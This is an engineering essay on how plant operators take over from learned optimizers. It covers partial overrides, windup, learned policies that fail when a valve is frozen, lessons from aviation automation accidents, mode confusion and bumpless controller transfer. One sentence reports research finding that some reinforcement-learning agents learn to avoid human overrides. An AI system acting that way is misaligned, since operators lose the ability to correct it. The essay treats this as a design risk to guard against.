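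Mietkiewicz and colleagues propose adding a "What If" display that would show the consequences of following the advice. Their model could produce one, but its ten-minute forecast would miss the flooding in the column example, which happens after 12 minutes. The forecast has to be at least as long as a slow takeover. Extending it takes more computing time, and modelling a whole plant this way is hard. For their third scenario, the researchers modelled only the parts they needed.

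### Whether explaining a move helps with a takeover

Explaining the optimizer's moves probably helps an operator decide whether to take over, and it may help them find the fault. After the takeover, though, these explanations give only indirect clues about how the plant will respond to the operator's moves.

In the earlier invented example, avoiding one wrong correction saved more time than getting oriented twice as fast. A display that lets the operator try a correction in simulation before making it could therefore save more time than a perfect account of the optimizer's reasons. But the simulation has to be right about the operating point, and a wrong simulation could lead an experienced operator to abandon a good decision. Better displays may also save little time, as happened with the arrows on the simulated ship.

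The formaldehyde experiments can't settle this, because they tested advice on handling faults, not explanations of a controller that had been running the plant. The AI system also remained available throughout, so nobody had to take over from a learned optimizer and continue without it.

The missing experiment would put experienced operators in front of a simulated column that a learned optimizer has been running for some time. One group would have ordinary trend screens. A second would also see SHAP explanations of the optimizer's moves, and a third would instead see the time to each limit and what would happen if the optimizer stopped. Each operator would take over twice, once at a familiar operating point with normal margins and once at an unfamiliar one close to flooding. The researchers would measure the time until the column is stable and whether it crosses a constraint, as well as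 the time of the first valve move. Some runs should contain no fault, so the researchers can count how often each display leads operators to switch off an optimizer that was working properly.

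## Overriding one variable while the optimizer keeps running

An operator who objects to one of the optimizer's moves can take over a single valve or setpoint and leave the rest under automatic control. This keeps most of the plant steady, but the optimizer may respond by moving other variables further than the operator moved the first one. A learned optimizer may also fail to respond when it should.

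### Forms of partial override

The most direct override removes one manipulated variable from the optimizer's control. On a distillation column, the operator can put the reflux valve on manual and adjust it while the optimizer still sets the feed. The operator can also fix the reflux flow setpoint, for example at 27 units, and let the underlying PID loop hold the flow there. A milder override narrows the range available to the optimizer. If the optimizer can normally choose any reflux flow between 20 and 40 units, the operator can lower the upper limit to 28.

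An operator who switches off a controller with twelve outputs has to control all twelve by hand at once, probably while dealing with whatever prompted the decision. Taking over one output avoids this and keeps most of the profit from optimization. It also gives the operator some of the manual practice that Bainbridge thought operators would lose to automation.

Even so, many operators switch everything off. Drawing on a long career in APC, Boder reports in *Switching off* that operators don't always try to find the part causing trouble and leave the rest on. The problem is worst with large controllers, so some APC packages let engineers divide them into smaller ones.

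### A 3-unit override that moves the feed by 6

Suppose a column has two manipulated variables, feed F and reflux R, and the plant earns more the more feed it processes. More reflux makes the product purer but adds to the load on the column. In invented units, the optimizer has to

maximize F, with

load: 2F + R ≤ 100

purity: 2R − F ≥ 25

The best point is F = 35 and R = 30, where both limits are active.

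Now the reflux pump starts to vibrate, and the operator holds R at 27. Purity then requires F to be at most 2 × 27 − 25 = 29. An optimizer that solves the problem again cuts the feed from 35 to 29. The load falls to 85, so the load limit no longer matters. The table shows the best response to this and some other overrides.

| Override | F | R | Load (at most 100) | Purity (at least 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
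| None | 35 | 30 | 100 | 25 |
| Hold R at 27 | 29 | 27 | 85 | 25 |
| Limit R to at most 28 | 31 | 28 | 90 | 25 |
| Hold R at 33 | 33.5 | 33 | 100 | 32.5 |
| Hold F at 36 | 36 | none works | – | – |

Lowering the reflux by 3 units reduces the feed four times as much as raising it by 3. If the pump can manage a reflux of 28, capping the reflux at 28 reduces the feed less than holding the reflux at 27. Holding the feed just one unit above its best value leaves no solution, because purity then needs a reflux of at least 30.5 and the load allows at most 28.

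Some APC packages also let operators drop a controlled variable, so that the controller ignores it. This is riskier than taking over a valve. If the operator dropped purity in this example, the optimizer would cut the reflux to its lower limit of 20 and raise the feed to 40, which would reduce the purity index to zero.

The effects can also reach other parts of the plant. If 35 units an hour keep arriving from upstream while the column takes only 29, the feed tank gains 6 units an hour. If the tank has room for 60 more, it fills in ten hours.

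### Two operators and one kind of controller

An operator who knows the controller well can predict this kind of response and decide whether to allow it. Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* (2026) describes two cases that Dave Strobhar, a human factors engineer, observed on units of the same type, both running under conventional APC.

In the first case, a belt broke on a fan-driven overhead cooler. Recognizing that the APC would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed, the operator adjusted the controller's model by hand so that it held the rates steady during the repair. The unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. In the second case, the APC cut the feed and the operator couldn't explain why, only that the APC had done it.

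These are anecdotes, and the magazine gives no temperatures or margins. Holding the feed steady with less cooling uses up margin, so the first operator's decision was sound only if the repair was quick enough. But that operator could at least weigh the cut in feed against the risk, which the second couldn't do. Another operator told Strobhar that APC "makes good operators better and bad operators worse."

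### When a learned policy doesn't adjust

Conventional APC normally re-solves its optimization problem at every step, treating a valve on manual as something it can measure but not move. A learned policy may instead turn readings into outputs using a rule it learned in training. If R was always free during training, that rule may be wrong when R is frozen.

In the example, such a policy may keep the feed at 35 and go on requesting a reflux of 30, which the control system ignores. Purity falls to 2 × 27 − 35 = 19. A policy that had learned to keep the load at 100 would do worse. Because the load is now 97, the policy would raise the feed to 36.5, and purity would fall to 17.5.

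There seems to be no published test of this on a process plant, but robotics researchers have studied a similar problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Curriculum Dynamics Randomization for Fault-Tolerant Robot Control* (2021) represents a damaged joint by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. A robot that had learned to walk with all eight joints working fell over when the output of a damaged leg dropped to zero. A plant allows more time to react than a falling robot does, and a held valve stays where the operator put it, while a damaged joint loses force. But the cause of the failure is the same, because the policy's training never included the loss of an output.

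### Telling the policy what it still controls

Engineers can give the policy extra inputs that indicate which variables are free. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) uses a continuous health value for each joint, because labeling joints only as healthy or failed leaves out what a weakened joint can still do.

For a plant, a variable's actual limits are more useful than a single number for how much freedom it has. A reflux limited to 22 to 24 has as much freedom as one limited to 36 to 38, but the best feed is 23 in the first case and 32 in the second.

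A policy can also infer which controls it has lost. *CAPABLE* (2026) describes an earlier robot-arm policy that used its recent history to compensate for an impaired joint without being told which one. Inference takes time, and a plant's control system already records which variables the operator has taken over. Inference is more useful when a valve is stuck and nobody has noticed.

The extra inputs help only if they vary during training. In each simulated run, engineers can freeze a randomly chosen variable at a random value and time. For the example column, the policy would then have to learn that the best feed for a frozen R is the smaller of 2R − 25 and (100 − R)/2.

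Random choices may miss the hardest cases. *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore repeatedly searches for the faults that the current policy handles worst and trains on those. *Cutting Your Losses* (2019) trains a controller to cope with losing some of its actuators at the worst possible moment. In a plant with 12 manipulated variables, there are only 12 ways to hold one and 66 ways to hold two, so engineers can also test all of them in simulation, at several values each.

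They should compare the results separately for each hold with the original policy's. In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026), researchers trained a comparison policy with a random fault in 80% of its runs. Its average performance improved, but under certain faults it did worse than a policy with ordinary training.

### Searching again at every step

A learned optimizer can also choose its action by search, as conventional APC does. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe one that ran the cooling plants of a university and a multi-purpose commercial building. It used 9% and 13% less energy than the existing rule-based controllers. Every five minutes, the program did the following:

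1. It generated about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all within the limits on those settings.
2. Neural networks predicted the energy use for each combination, along with 24 quantities that had limits of their own.
3. The program discarded every combination that it predicted would break a limit.
4. It usually picked the remaining combination with the best predicted energy use.

An operator's hold is easy to add to the first step. If R has to be 27, the program generates only combinations with R at 27, so it can't choose another value. In the third step, the program adds a margin that grows when its ten networks disagree, which should make it more cautious if the operator holds a variable at an unusual value.

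Keeping purity within its limit still depends on the predictions. Luo and colleagues first trained their networks on data in which the old controller had rarely varied many of the settings, and the networks' predictions often did not change with the settings. A network trained on a column whose reflux stayed at 30 could have the same flaw and wrongly predict that purity is within its limit at F = 35. Luo and colleagues caught the problem by checking the networks against a few dozen known relationships, such as the effect of running two chillers instead of one. A plant could add similar checks with one variable frozen.

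The program also chose an uncertain but promising action 5% of the time, about once every 100 minutes, to gather data. These experiments should be off during an override, because the operator needs to know that any surprise comes from the process. Learning during an override also needs care. Langlois and Everitt (2021) proved in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that some common algorithms learn as if overrides never happened, while others learn to avoid them.

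### Preventing windup

An override can also cause trouble when it ends, because a controller with an integral term keeps adding up the error while the operator holds its valve. This is called windup. Suppose the term raises the requested reflux by 0.1 units per minute for each unit that purity falls short. If purity is 6 units short for 30 minutes, the request climbs by 18 units, from 27 to 45. When the operator releases the valve, the reflux jumps to 45. With the feed at 35, the load is then 115, and the column floods.

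The standard remedy makes the controller's output follow the held value during the override, so that the controller resumes from 27 when the override ends. A learned policy can also wind up if it stores past errors or calculates each move from its own last output. It should receive the actual reflux as an input and calculate its next move from that.

### When too few variables are left

Each override leaves the optimizer with fewer ways to respond. With two free variables, it can generally hold at most two quantities at exact targets, and sometimes not even two. Suppose the remaining valves, a and b, change two neighbouring temperatures by

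T₁: 1.0a + 0.9b

T₂: 0.9a + 0.8b

To raise T₁ by one degree without changing T₂, the controller has to close the first valve by 80 points and open the second by 90. A third valve might have made this easy, but the operator has just taken manual control of it.

Before an override takes effect, the optimizer should therefore check that some setting of the free variables satisfies every limit and can be reached with reasonably small moves. If the check fails, the optimizer can first relax limits that protect only money, in an order the plant's staff have agreed beforehand. With the feed held at 36, for instance, it could set the reflux to 28 and accept a purity of 20. If that isn't acceptable or isn't enough, it should warn the operator and release all its remaining variables to conventional control. It shouldn't refuse the override, because the operator may know about a leak that no sensor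 has detected.

Luo and colleagues' controller had a rule of this kind. Limits sometimes conflicted and left no allowed combination of settings, and the plant then went back to its rule-based controller.

Operators can also restrict the optimizer gradually. Boder once investigated why a refinery had switched off the optimizer on a catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Over time, operators had tightened the limits on most of the variables until the optimizer had nothing left to optimize. He calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers.

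A few sites prevent old limits from piling up by letting operators change only essential limits or switch the whole controller off, but this removes most partial overrides. Giving each override an expiry time also prevents the buildup and keeps partial overrides available.

### A procedure for one variable

For the vibrating reflux pump, a partial override could go as follows.

1. **Preview the response.** The display simulates the hold and shows that the feed will fall to 29 and the feed tank will fill in ten hours.
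2. **Apply the override in a safe order.** If the reflux drops first, purity falls below its limit until the feed catches up. The optimizer should cut the feed to 29 before the reflux goes down to 27.
3. **Watch named variables.** The operator watches feed, purity, load and tank level against the preview. If the feed has not started to fall within ten minutes, the operator leaves the reflux alone and steps down fully.
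4. **Set an expiry.** Four hours is well within the ten that the tank allows. At expiry, an alarm asks the operator to renew or end the hold. The variable shouldn't go back automatically, since a technician may be working on the pump.
5. **Return the variable.** The operator checks that the optimizer's request matches the actual reflux, then lets the reflux rise to 30 before the feed goes back up to 35.

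The preview has to run the actual policy against a model of the plant. A preview that solves the optimization problem instead would show a feed of 29 even if the policy will keep it at 35. The preview should also show which limit causes the cut because, according to *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers*, plant engineers and operators have to work out limits and the relationships between variables as part of their job.

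Commercial software already does something similar for conventional APC. Chemical Processing describes a program from AspenTech that takes a snapshot of the controller, simulates changes to one variable after another and ranks the results. Specialists at Dow who tried it felt they learned little more from it than from their existing tools. It may be more useful to an operator like the one who couldn't explain the cut in feed.

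### When to switch everything off instead

A partial override is the wrong choice if the optimizer may be faulty. Suppose a purity sensor reads too high, so the optimizer keeps raising the feed. If the operator takes over only the reflux, the optimizer still controls the feed and may undo each correction. Taking over only the feed would stop the immediate problem, but the optimizer would still set the reflux using the bad reading.

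Overriding one variable is also dangerous when the plant depends on fast, coordinated moves, because freezing one valve can make the optimizer's moves of the other valve harmful. The operator would do better to hand both valves to a simpler automatic controller.

Partial override suits a local problem in a plant that is otherwise running normally. Hebert (2012) warns in *Under the Hood with MPC* that even conventional model predictive control is not designed for abnormal situations. In a major upset, a learned optimizer may be far outside the conditions it was trained on, and the operator has no time to predict its response to each override. Dividing control can also cause mode confusion, especially after a shift change, when the new operator may not know which variables are on hold.

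In the column example, an operator who switches the optimizer off completely and then lowers the reflux to 27 gets a purity of 19 if the feed stays at 35. If the operator overrides only the reflux and leaves the policy that fills up the load running, purity falls to 17.5, and the operator may be slower to notice because they expect the optimizer to maintain purity. Unless engineers have tested the policy with that variable frozen, the operator should therefore switch the optimizer off completely, provided that a conventional controller can hold the column where it is.

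## What aviation accidents show about control handed back in a bad state

When an autopilot disconnects, pilots take over everything it was controlling at once, like operators who switch an optimizer off. Investigators have used flight recorders to reconstruct some of the worst cases second by second. In some accidents, the automation had been correcting a growing problem and disconnected when the aircraft was almost beyond correction. In others, the crew thought the automation was controlling something that it wasn't. We can't estimate from these cases how often handovers fail, since nobody investigates the ones that go well.

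### China Airlines 006: level wings and a turning wheel

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet. Its outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three and lost all power about a minute and a half later. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. Pilots normally correct this with the rudder on the tail fin, but this autopilot couldn't move the rudder. It could only turn the control wheel, which moves surfaces on the wings, and its limit was about 23 degrees to the left.

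The table shows the recorder data from the *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

| Time | Control wheel, turned left | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° (autopilot's limit) | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° | level |
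| 10:14:33 | about 22° | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° | 64° right |

Until 10:13:58, the instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude gave the captain no reason to worry. Apart from the falling airspeed, the only clear sign of trouble was the position of the control wheel, which he wasn't holding and didn't normally look at. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control.

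Masking explains only part of the accident. For the next 52 seconds, the attitude instrument showed a growing roll to the right, but the captain missed it because he was watching the airspeed indicator beside it. He then disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. Within about four seconds, the wheel returned to the centre, which removed the inadequate correction. He then turned it to the right, which probably made the roll worse. The aircraft fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The crew thought their attitude instruments had failed. The captain regained control only at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the clouds. Two people were seriously injured.

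The correct response was simple, and the crew had 3 minutes and 40 seconds to carry it out. The procedure in the training manual was to add thrust and adjust the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, and only then to disconnect the autopilot. The same engine had lost power on two earlier flights, and those crews had restarted it at a lower altitude and flown on.

An alarm on the wheel's position could have helped. If the wheel turned steadily between the recorded values, an alarm set at half of the autopilot's range would have sounded at about 10:12:50, 53 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and two minutes before the captain disconnected it.

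The autopilot hid the roll by moving the wheel, much as the controller in the earlier example hid the fouled reboiler by adjusting the steam valve. But a plant operator has an advantage over a pilot, because a valve switched to manual normally stays where it was, which preserves the last correction.

### American Eagle 4184: half a second of warning

On 31 October 1994, an American Eagle ATR 72, a twin-engine turboprop, was circling on autopilot in freezing drizzle while it waited to land in Chicago. Ice formed on the wings behind the inflatable rubber strips that break ice off the front edge. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996), one pilot remarked on ice about nine minutes before the aircraft went out of control, and the first officer mentioned it again two minutes before. The crew did not discuss it further either time.

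As the aircraft descended and its flaps retracted, the wings met the air at a steeper angle. When this angle of attack passed 5 degrees, the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft, began to move by themselves. About half a second later, they swung abruptly almost to their limit and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the ground about 24 seconds after the ailerons first moved, and all 68 people on board died.

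To recover, the pilots had to hold the wheel against a strong force and keep the angle of attack low. The ailerons returned almost to neutral when the angle fell, but then the nose came up, the angle passed 5 degrees again and the ailerons slammed over a second time. Raising the nose is the natural reaction in a dive, but here it seems to have caused the second deflection.

A display of the autopilot's effort could have warned the 747's captain, but it probably wouldn't have helped this crew much. The recorded sequence shows a sudden change in the ailerons at a certain angle, with no long build-up. A pilot flying by hand might have felt something earlier, though it isn't clear how much warning that would have given. The US Federal Aviation Administration's review *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212* says that an autopilot may mask changes that a pilot could feel through the controls.

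American and French investigators disagreed, in findings reproduced on the FAA's website, about whether the crew should have anticipated the danger. According to the NTSB (2022), keeping the wings level at the onset required 60 pounds of force. The BEA (2022), the French investigation agency, replies that the airline and its crews had been warned that the autopilot could disconnect in such icing and the aircraft could then roll.

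According to the NTSB, the manufacturer's 1989 warning could be read to mean that the ailerons would only become stiff, and the manufacturer's simulator software for icing did not include the abrupt movement or the force on the wheel. A pilot who knew about the danger could still have first experienced it in flight.

A column just short of flooding can also run smoothly, with its valves hardly moving, until a small rise in vapour flow abruptly changes its behaviour. Operators need to know how close the column is to that point, and they need simulator practice that includes what happens beyond it.

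### Bournemouth: full thrust with the wrong trim

On the night of 23 September 2007, a Boeing 737 with 137 people on board was approaching Bournemouth in cloud. The autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, had reduced the engines to idle to slow the aircraft, as the pilots intended. It then disconnected for reasons investigators never established, leaving the engines at idle. The autopilot kept the aircraft on its descent path by gradually raising the nose. It also adjusted the stabilizer, the movable horizontal tail surface, to hold the nose there.

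The failure looked like a normal approach until the speed fell below the target of 135 knots, because the pilots expected the speed to fall and it fell at about the expected rate. The *Report on the serious incident to Boeing 737-3Q8, registration G-THOF* (2009), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), found that a red warning light had been flashing. But the same light routinely flashes amber during an approach, and neither pilot noticed that it was red. The recorded speed fell by 1 to 1.5 knots per second, so the crew had only about 17 to 25 seconds between the target speed and the stall warning, which came at about 110 knots.

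The commander responded with full thrust. On this aircraft, the engines hang below the wings, so more thrust pushes the nose up. Pilots counter this with the elevator, a smaller surface hinged to the stabilizer. The commander pushed the control column fully forward, but the elevator could not overcome the combined nose-up effect of the stabilizer's setting and full thrust. The nose rose to 44 degrees, the speed fell to 82 knots and the aircraft stalled. The crew regained control as the nose dropped and they reduced the thrust.

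Boeing's simulation showed that the pilots would have had 6.1 degrees more elevator to work with if the stabilizer had been set for the intended approach speed. Using the rated thrust for an aborted landing would have given them 1.7 degrees more. But the airline's checklist for an approaching stall called for maximum thrust and included nothing about the stabilizer.

The autothrottle on the same aircraft disconnected again four weeks later, and the warning was active for 31 seconds. The speed fell only to 128 knots. The crew added moderate thrust, moved the stabilizer slightly nose-down twice, and kept the nose below 8 degrees. The two events differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the second shows that recovery can be undramatic when it starts earlier.

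An optimizer could create the same trap in a plant. Suppose operators have learned to add steam when a column's purity falls, but the optimizer has cut the condenser's cooling to save power. The extra steam makes vapour that the condenser can't turn back into liquid, so the pressure rises. Adding steam would have been correct at the usual cooling setting. A display should therefore mark every control that is far from the position for which the emergency procedure was written.

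### When the crew is wrong about the mode

In the Bournemouth incident, the pilots also didn't know that the autothrottle was off. This is mode confusion, a mismatch between what people believe the automation is controlling and what it is actually controlling. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who study how people work with automation, describe the classic mode error as an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one. If automation can change modes by itself, people can also go wrong by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods use the term "automation surprise" for cases where the system then does something its users didn't expect.

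In a simulator study that Sarter and Woods published in 1994, 20 airline pilots used the flight management system of a Boeing 737. Most of their difficulties came from losing track of the active mode or not fully understanding how the modes interact. These problems arose mainly in unusual situations when time was short. In a later study of the more automated Airbus A320, Sarter and Woods found more cases where pilots intervened late or not at all.

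Pilots can even lose track of a change they made themselves. The AAIB (2009) describes a Boeing 757 at Gatwick whose commander became confused because the aircraft's attitude didn't look normal. He had disconnected the autothrottle while flying manually, but according to a summary of the AAIB bulletin, neither pilot realized this. They had also forgotten that the speed brakes were extended.

A well-known accident of this kind is Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777 that struck a seawall at San Francisco in July 2013. The pilot flying wanted to descend faster but chose a mode that made the autothrottle add power for a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it left the levers where they were and no longer controlled the speed, though the crew assumed it still did. The speed fell more than 30 knots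 below the target of 137, and the plane was less than 100 feet above the ground when the crew tried to abort the landing. Three passengers died. The NTSB's 2014 report blamed the crew's mismanaged descent and poor monitoring, but listed the complexity of the automation and weaknesses in its documentation and training as contributing factors.

A control loop in a plant can behave like HOLD. Suppose an optimizer keeps a column's temperature on target by sending a new steam setpoint to a flow loop every minute. When someone switches the optimizer off, the flow loop holds the last setpoint, 12 tonnes an hour. The screen shows "AUTO" because the loop is still controlling the steam flow, but nothing is controlling the temperature. If the feed then rises by 10%, the steam flow stays the same and the column cools, while the operator expects the temperature to be corrected automatically.

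The status display could avoid this by naming the controlled variable. For example, "Steam flow held at 12 t/h, temperature not controlled" is longer than "AUTO", but it shows the operator what has changed.

### Air France 447: a good state and no agreed picture

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

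Unlike the 747, this aircraft was easy to recover when the automation disconnected. It was flying level at normal cruising speed, and the crew could have kept it there by holding roughly the same nose angle and thrust until the speed readings returned, which took less than a minute. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, and the crew never agreed on what was happening.

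The stall warning made this harder. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings, and the warning stopped although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed.

The recoverable operating points described earlier are not enough to prevent this kind of accident. A sensor failure in a plant can also disconnect the optimizer while the column is steady, and an operator who doesn't know which readings to trust may then make the first harmful move. The safest first step is often to leave the valves alone, as long as the unit doesn't run away. The screen should mark the suspect readings and show which limits and automatic protections no longer apply. An alarm that loses its sensor should change to "unknown" instead of going quiet.

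### Where plants differ from aircraft

The most important difference, which Bainbridge pointed out, is that many plants can be stopped, unlike an aircraft in flight. An operator who doesn't understand what is happening can often let the column idle, while the captain of the 747 had to keep flying. Operators lose this advantage if they hesitate too long because a shutdown is expensive.

Operators at most plants also have more time than the 24 seconds the ATR crew had, and they don't have to work against strong physical forces or a false sense of which way is up. For these reasons, the accidents are a poor guide to how long a plant takeover takes or how likely it is to fail.

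In other respects plants are worse off than aircraft. Many aircraft of each type are in service, so one crew's bad experience can warn the others. Five incidents on the closely related ATR 42 preceded the American Eagle crash, although the industry made too little use of them. A learned optimizer on one column has no such fleet, and retraining can change its behaviour. The autopilots in these accidents also followed fixed rules that engineers could look up afterwards.

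### What aviation changed, and whether it helped

After the American Eagle crash, the FAA required pilots of aircraft with similar controls and de-icing equipment to leave severe icing when they saw certain signs, such as ice behind the protected part of the wing. It banned use of the autopilot in those conditions and told pilots to hold the control wheel firmly if they had to disconnect the autopilot. These rules put the pilot back in control before the autopilot reaches its limit.

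Earlier fixes for the same aircraft had failed. The manufacturer added small fins to the wings to smooth the airflow over the ailerons. According to the NTSB, the FAA thought the fins would remove the problem, but the fins only raised the angle of attack at which it began. A plant could make the same mistake by tuning an optimizer so that it runs smoothly closer to flooding, then assuming the danger is gone.

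Rules for warnings have improved unevenly. European standards that took effect in December 2007 required both a light and a sound when an autopilot disconnects, but only a caution, which could be silent, when autothrust disconnects. The AAIB noted that the 737's ambiguous light would have met these rules on a new aircraft, and asked the European regulator to review them. To see how often pilots miss the light, it also checked a sample of 2,354 flights and found that the warning stayed on for more than nine seconds in 2.5% of them. It called this a first look and not a reliable rate.

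Regulators have also emphasized manual flying more. In 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow, and it adopted a rule requiring simulator training in full stalls, upsets and flight without reliable airspeed. In a November 2022 advisory circular on flightpath management, the FAA treated manual flying, the use of automation and monitoring as parts of one skill, and recommended that airlines train pilots to move between levels of automation and to know at all times what is controlling the aircraft.

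It is hard to tell how much these measures help, because accidents are rare and many things changed at once. Practice probably helps pilots recover an aircraft more than it helps them notice that they need to. A 2004 paper for the British regulator, which the AAIB quotes, reported that people are poor at detecting failures in automation that is always reliable, and that training does little to change this. People monitored well when the reliability varied, but no plant would make its optimizer less reliable to keep operators alert.

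Technical faults have also persisted. In 1992, seven years after the China Airlines accident, the NTSB warned that autopilot faults on the 747 could still start slow rolls that crews might notice too late. In March 2024, the autothrottle of a newer 737 disconnected during take-off, probably because of a known problem with an older version of a motor. The AAIB found that the engines ran at 84.5% of their rated fan speed instead of 92.8%, and that the aircraft left the ground close to the end of the runway. The crew did not add power until the aircraft reached 450 feet.

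### What a plant should show and announce

A plant's display should show control effort as well as outcome. It should show how far each valve can still move and how far it is usually open at the same feed rate. A steam valve that is 80% open may be normal at high load but a sign of fouling at low load.

The warning has to come while enough control is left. If a valve is opening steadily,

time left = (100 − valve position) / rate of opening

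Suppose a steam valve is opening by 0.5 points per minute. In the earlier invented example, a slow takeover with one correction took 31 minutes, so the alarm has to sound when the valve is 84.5% open. An alarm at 95% would leave only 10 minutes. If the operator also needs 10 points of valve travel to correct the problem, the alarm has to sound at 74.5%. Many valves have little effect over the last part of their travel. For those, the formula should use the last useful position instead of 100.

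Slow fouling needs a separate alarm. A valve that is 90% open and opens by another half a point a day seems to have weeks left, but a sudden disturbance could use up the remaining 10 points in minutes. An alarm that sounds when the reserve falls below a minimum, such as 15 points, covers this case. Neither alarm would catch a sudden change like the one in the ATR's ailerons, so the display should also show how close the plant is to each known limit where its behavior changes abruptly, such as flooding.

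Finally, the automation should never change mode silently, even when the change is harmless or the operator caused it. The announcement should have its own sound and a light that doesn't also flash for routine events. It should identify what the automation has stopped controlling and stay on until someone acknowledges it. But if an optimizer changes mode every few minutes, operators will soon learn to ignore the sound. Engineers then have to reduce the number of modes or changes, because a louder alarm would repeat the mistake with the amber light.

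## Stepping down from the optimizer to conventional control and then to manual

When the captain of the China Airlines 747 disconnected the autopilot, he went from automatic to manual control in one step. Plant operators can usually step down in stages, because the plant still has the conventional controls that ran the unit before the optimizer was installed. They can hand the unit to those controls first and operate the valves themselves later, if at all. This works only if the conventional controls can start from the current valve positions and hold the unit where the optimizer left it.

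### What each stage still does for the operator

| Stage | What it still does | When to stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizer, with the operator choosing the targets | Moves the unit to the chosen conditions and corrects disturbances on the way | The optimizer and its sensors are sound, and there is no hurry |
| APC | Coordinates several valves and keeps the unit within its constraints | Its model fits the current conditions |
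| Regulatory loops at their last setpoints | Hold individual flows, levels, pressures and temperatures | APC is off or predicts badly, and the unit is steady |
| Single loops in manual | Alarms and interlocks still work, but nothing corrects the valve | One loop has a bad sensor, a sticking valve or a growing oscillation |

Operators rarely need all four stages. If APC works at the current operating point, they can stop there and run the unit that way for weeks. With only the regulatory loops running, operators have to adjust the setpoints when the feed changes, as in the earlier steam-flow example, but the loops still move the valves. Manual control makes sense mainly for the one loop that has a problem, while the others stay on automatic.

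Plants without APC can build a simpler middle stage. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, argues that PID loops connected by selectors can keep a process at changing constraints without a model-based controller, which academics long thought necessary. In one of his examples, an operator sets the opening of a valve that lets oil and gas in from a well. A pressure controller calculates the largest opening that keeps the well at 170 bar or more, and a selector sends the smaller of the two values to the valve. The operator can always reduce the flow but can't damage the reservoir by opening the valve too far.

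A distillation column could have a similar selector on its steam valve, so that an operator who raises the temperature setpoint too far doesn't flood the column. If two limits can conflict, the selector for the more important one goes last, closest to the valve. In Skogestad's simulated cow barn, fresh air has priority over warmth, so on a very cold day the fan keeps running and the temperature drops. He reports that these schemes worked well in simulation. But he warns that noisy measurements can make them switch back and forth rapidly, and that much of the theory about their stability is missing.

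### Starting a standby controller without a jump

Suppose a column normally runs at 100 degrees at the bottom. The optimizer has moved it to 112 degrees, with the steam valve 50% open. A PI loop (a PID loop without the derivative term) is on standby with this rule:

output = 2·e + 0.1·∫e dt

The output is the valve opening in percent, e is in degrees and time is in minutes. The loop's setpoint is still 100, so e is −12 and the integral term winds up, falling by 1.2 points a minute, or 576 points over eight hours. When the operator switches to this loop, the steam valve immediately closes from 50% to 0. The column then cools past 100 degrees and keeps cooling, because the integral term has to climb back before the valve can open. Even at 80 degrees, it climbs by only 2 points a minute, so the valve would stay shut for about four hours.

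Simple anti-windup stops the integral term from changing further once the output reaches 0 or 100%. This prevents the four-hour delay, but the valve still closes abruptly when the standby loop takes over, because the loop's output is 0 while the valve is 50% open.

Tracking, the remedy already described for overrides, solves this second problem. The standby loop keeps correcting its integral term I so that its own output u follows the actual valve position:

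dI/dt = K_I·e + (u_actual − u) / T_t

T_t is the tracking time, which sets how quickly the output follows. As long as e stays at −12, the output settles at

u = u_actual + K_I·T_t·e

With a tracking time of 1 minute, this is 48.8%, and the valve moves by a harmless 1.2 points at the switch. With a tracking time of 20 minutes, it is 26%, and the valve jumps by 24 points. The jump disappears in both cases if the loop's setpoint also follows the measured temperature during standby, because e is then zero. Engineers can get the same result by calculating the integral term at the moment of the switch:

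I = u_actual − K_P·e

With the setpoint at 112, this gives 50, and the loop holds the column where it is. The operator can then lower the setpoint. Changing it to 100 in one step would make the proportional term close the valve by 24 points, whereas a ramp of 0.5 degrees a minute closes it by about 1 point in the first minute.

The setpoint of a loop that enforces a limit must not follow the measurement. The setpoint of Skogestad's well controller has to stay at 170 bar, because if it followed the pressure down to 150 bar, it would no longer protect the reservoir. Such a loop still needs anti-windup while another controller controls the valve.

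Most of this bookkeeping is unnecessary if each controller calculates only the change in valve position and a shared integrator adds that change to the current position. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) describes an experiment that switched from manual to PI control, then to a more advanced controller and back. The output didn't jump, even when the switch happened while the process was still changing.

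APC is harder to start than a PI loop because it has more than one number to initialize. It needs an estimate of the plant's current state, including the effects of valve moves that haven't shown up in the measurements yet. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) describes one technique, in which two controllers run in parallel. At the switch, the software gives the incoming controller the internal state that best matches the actual past inputs and outputs. In a plant, APC should receive the optimizer's actual valve moves the whole time it is on standby.

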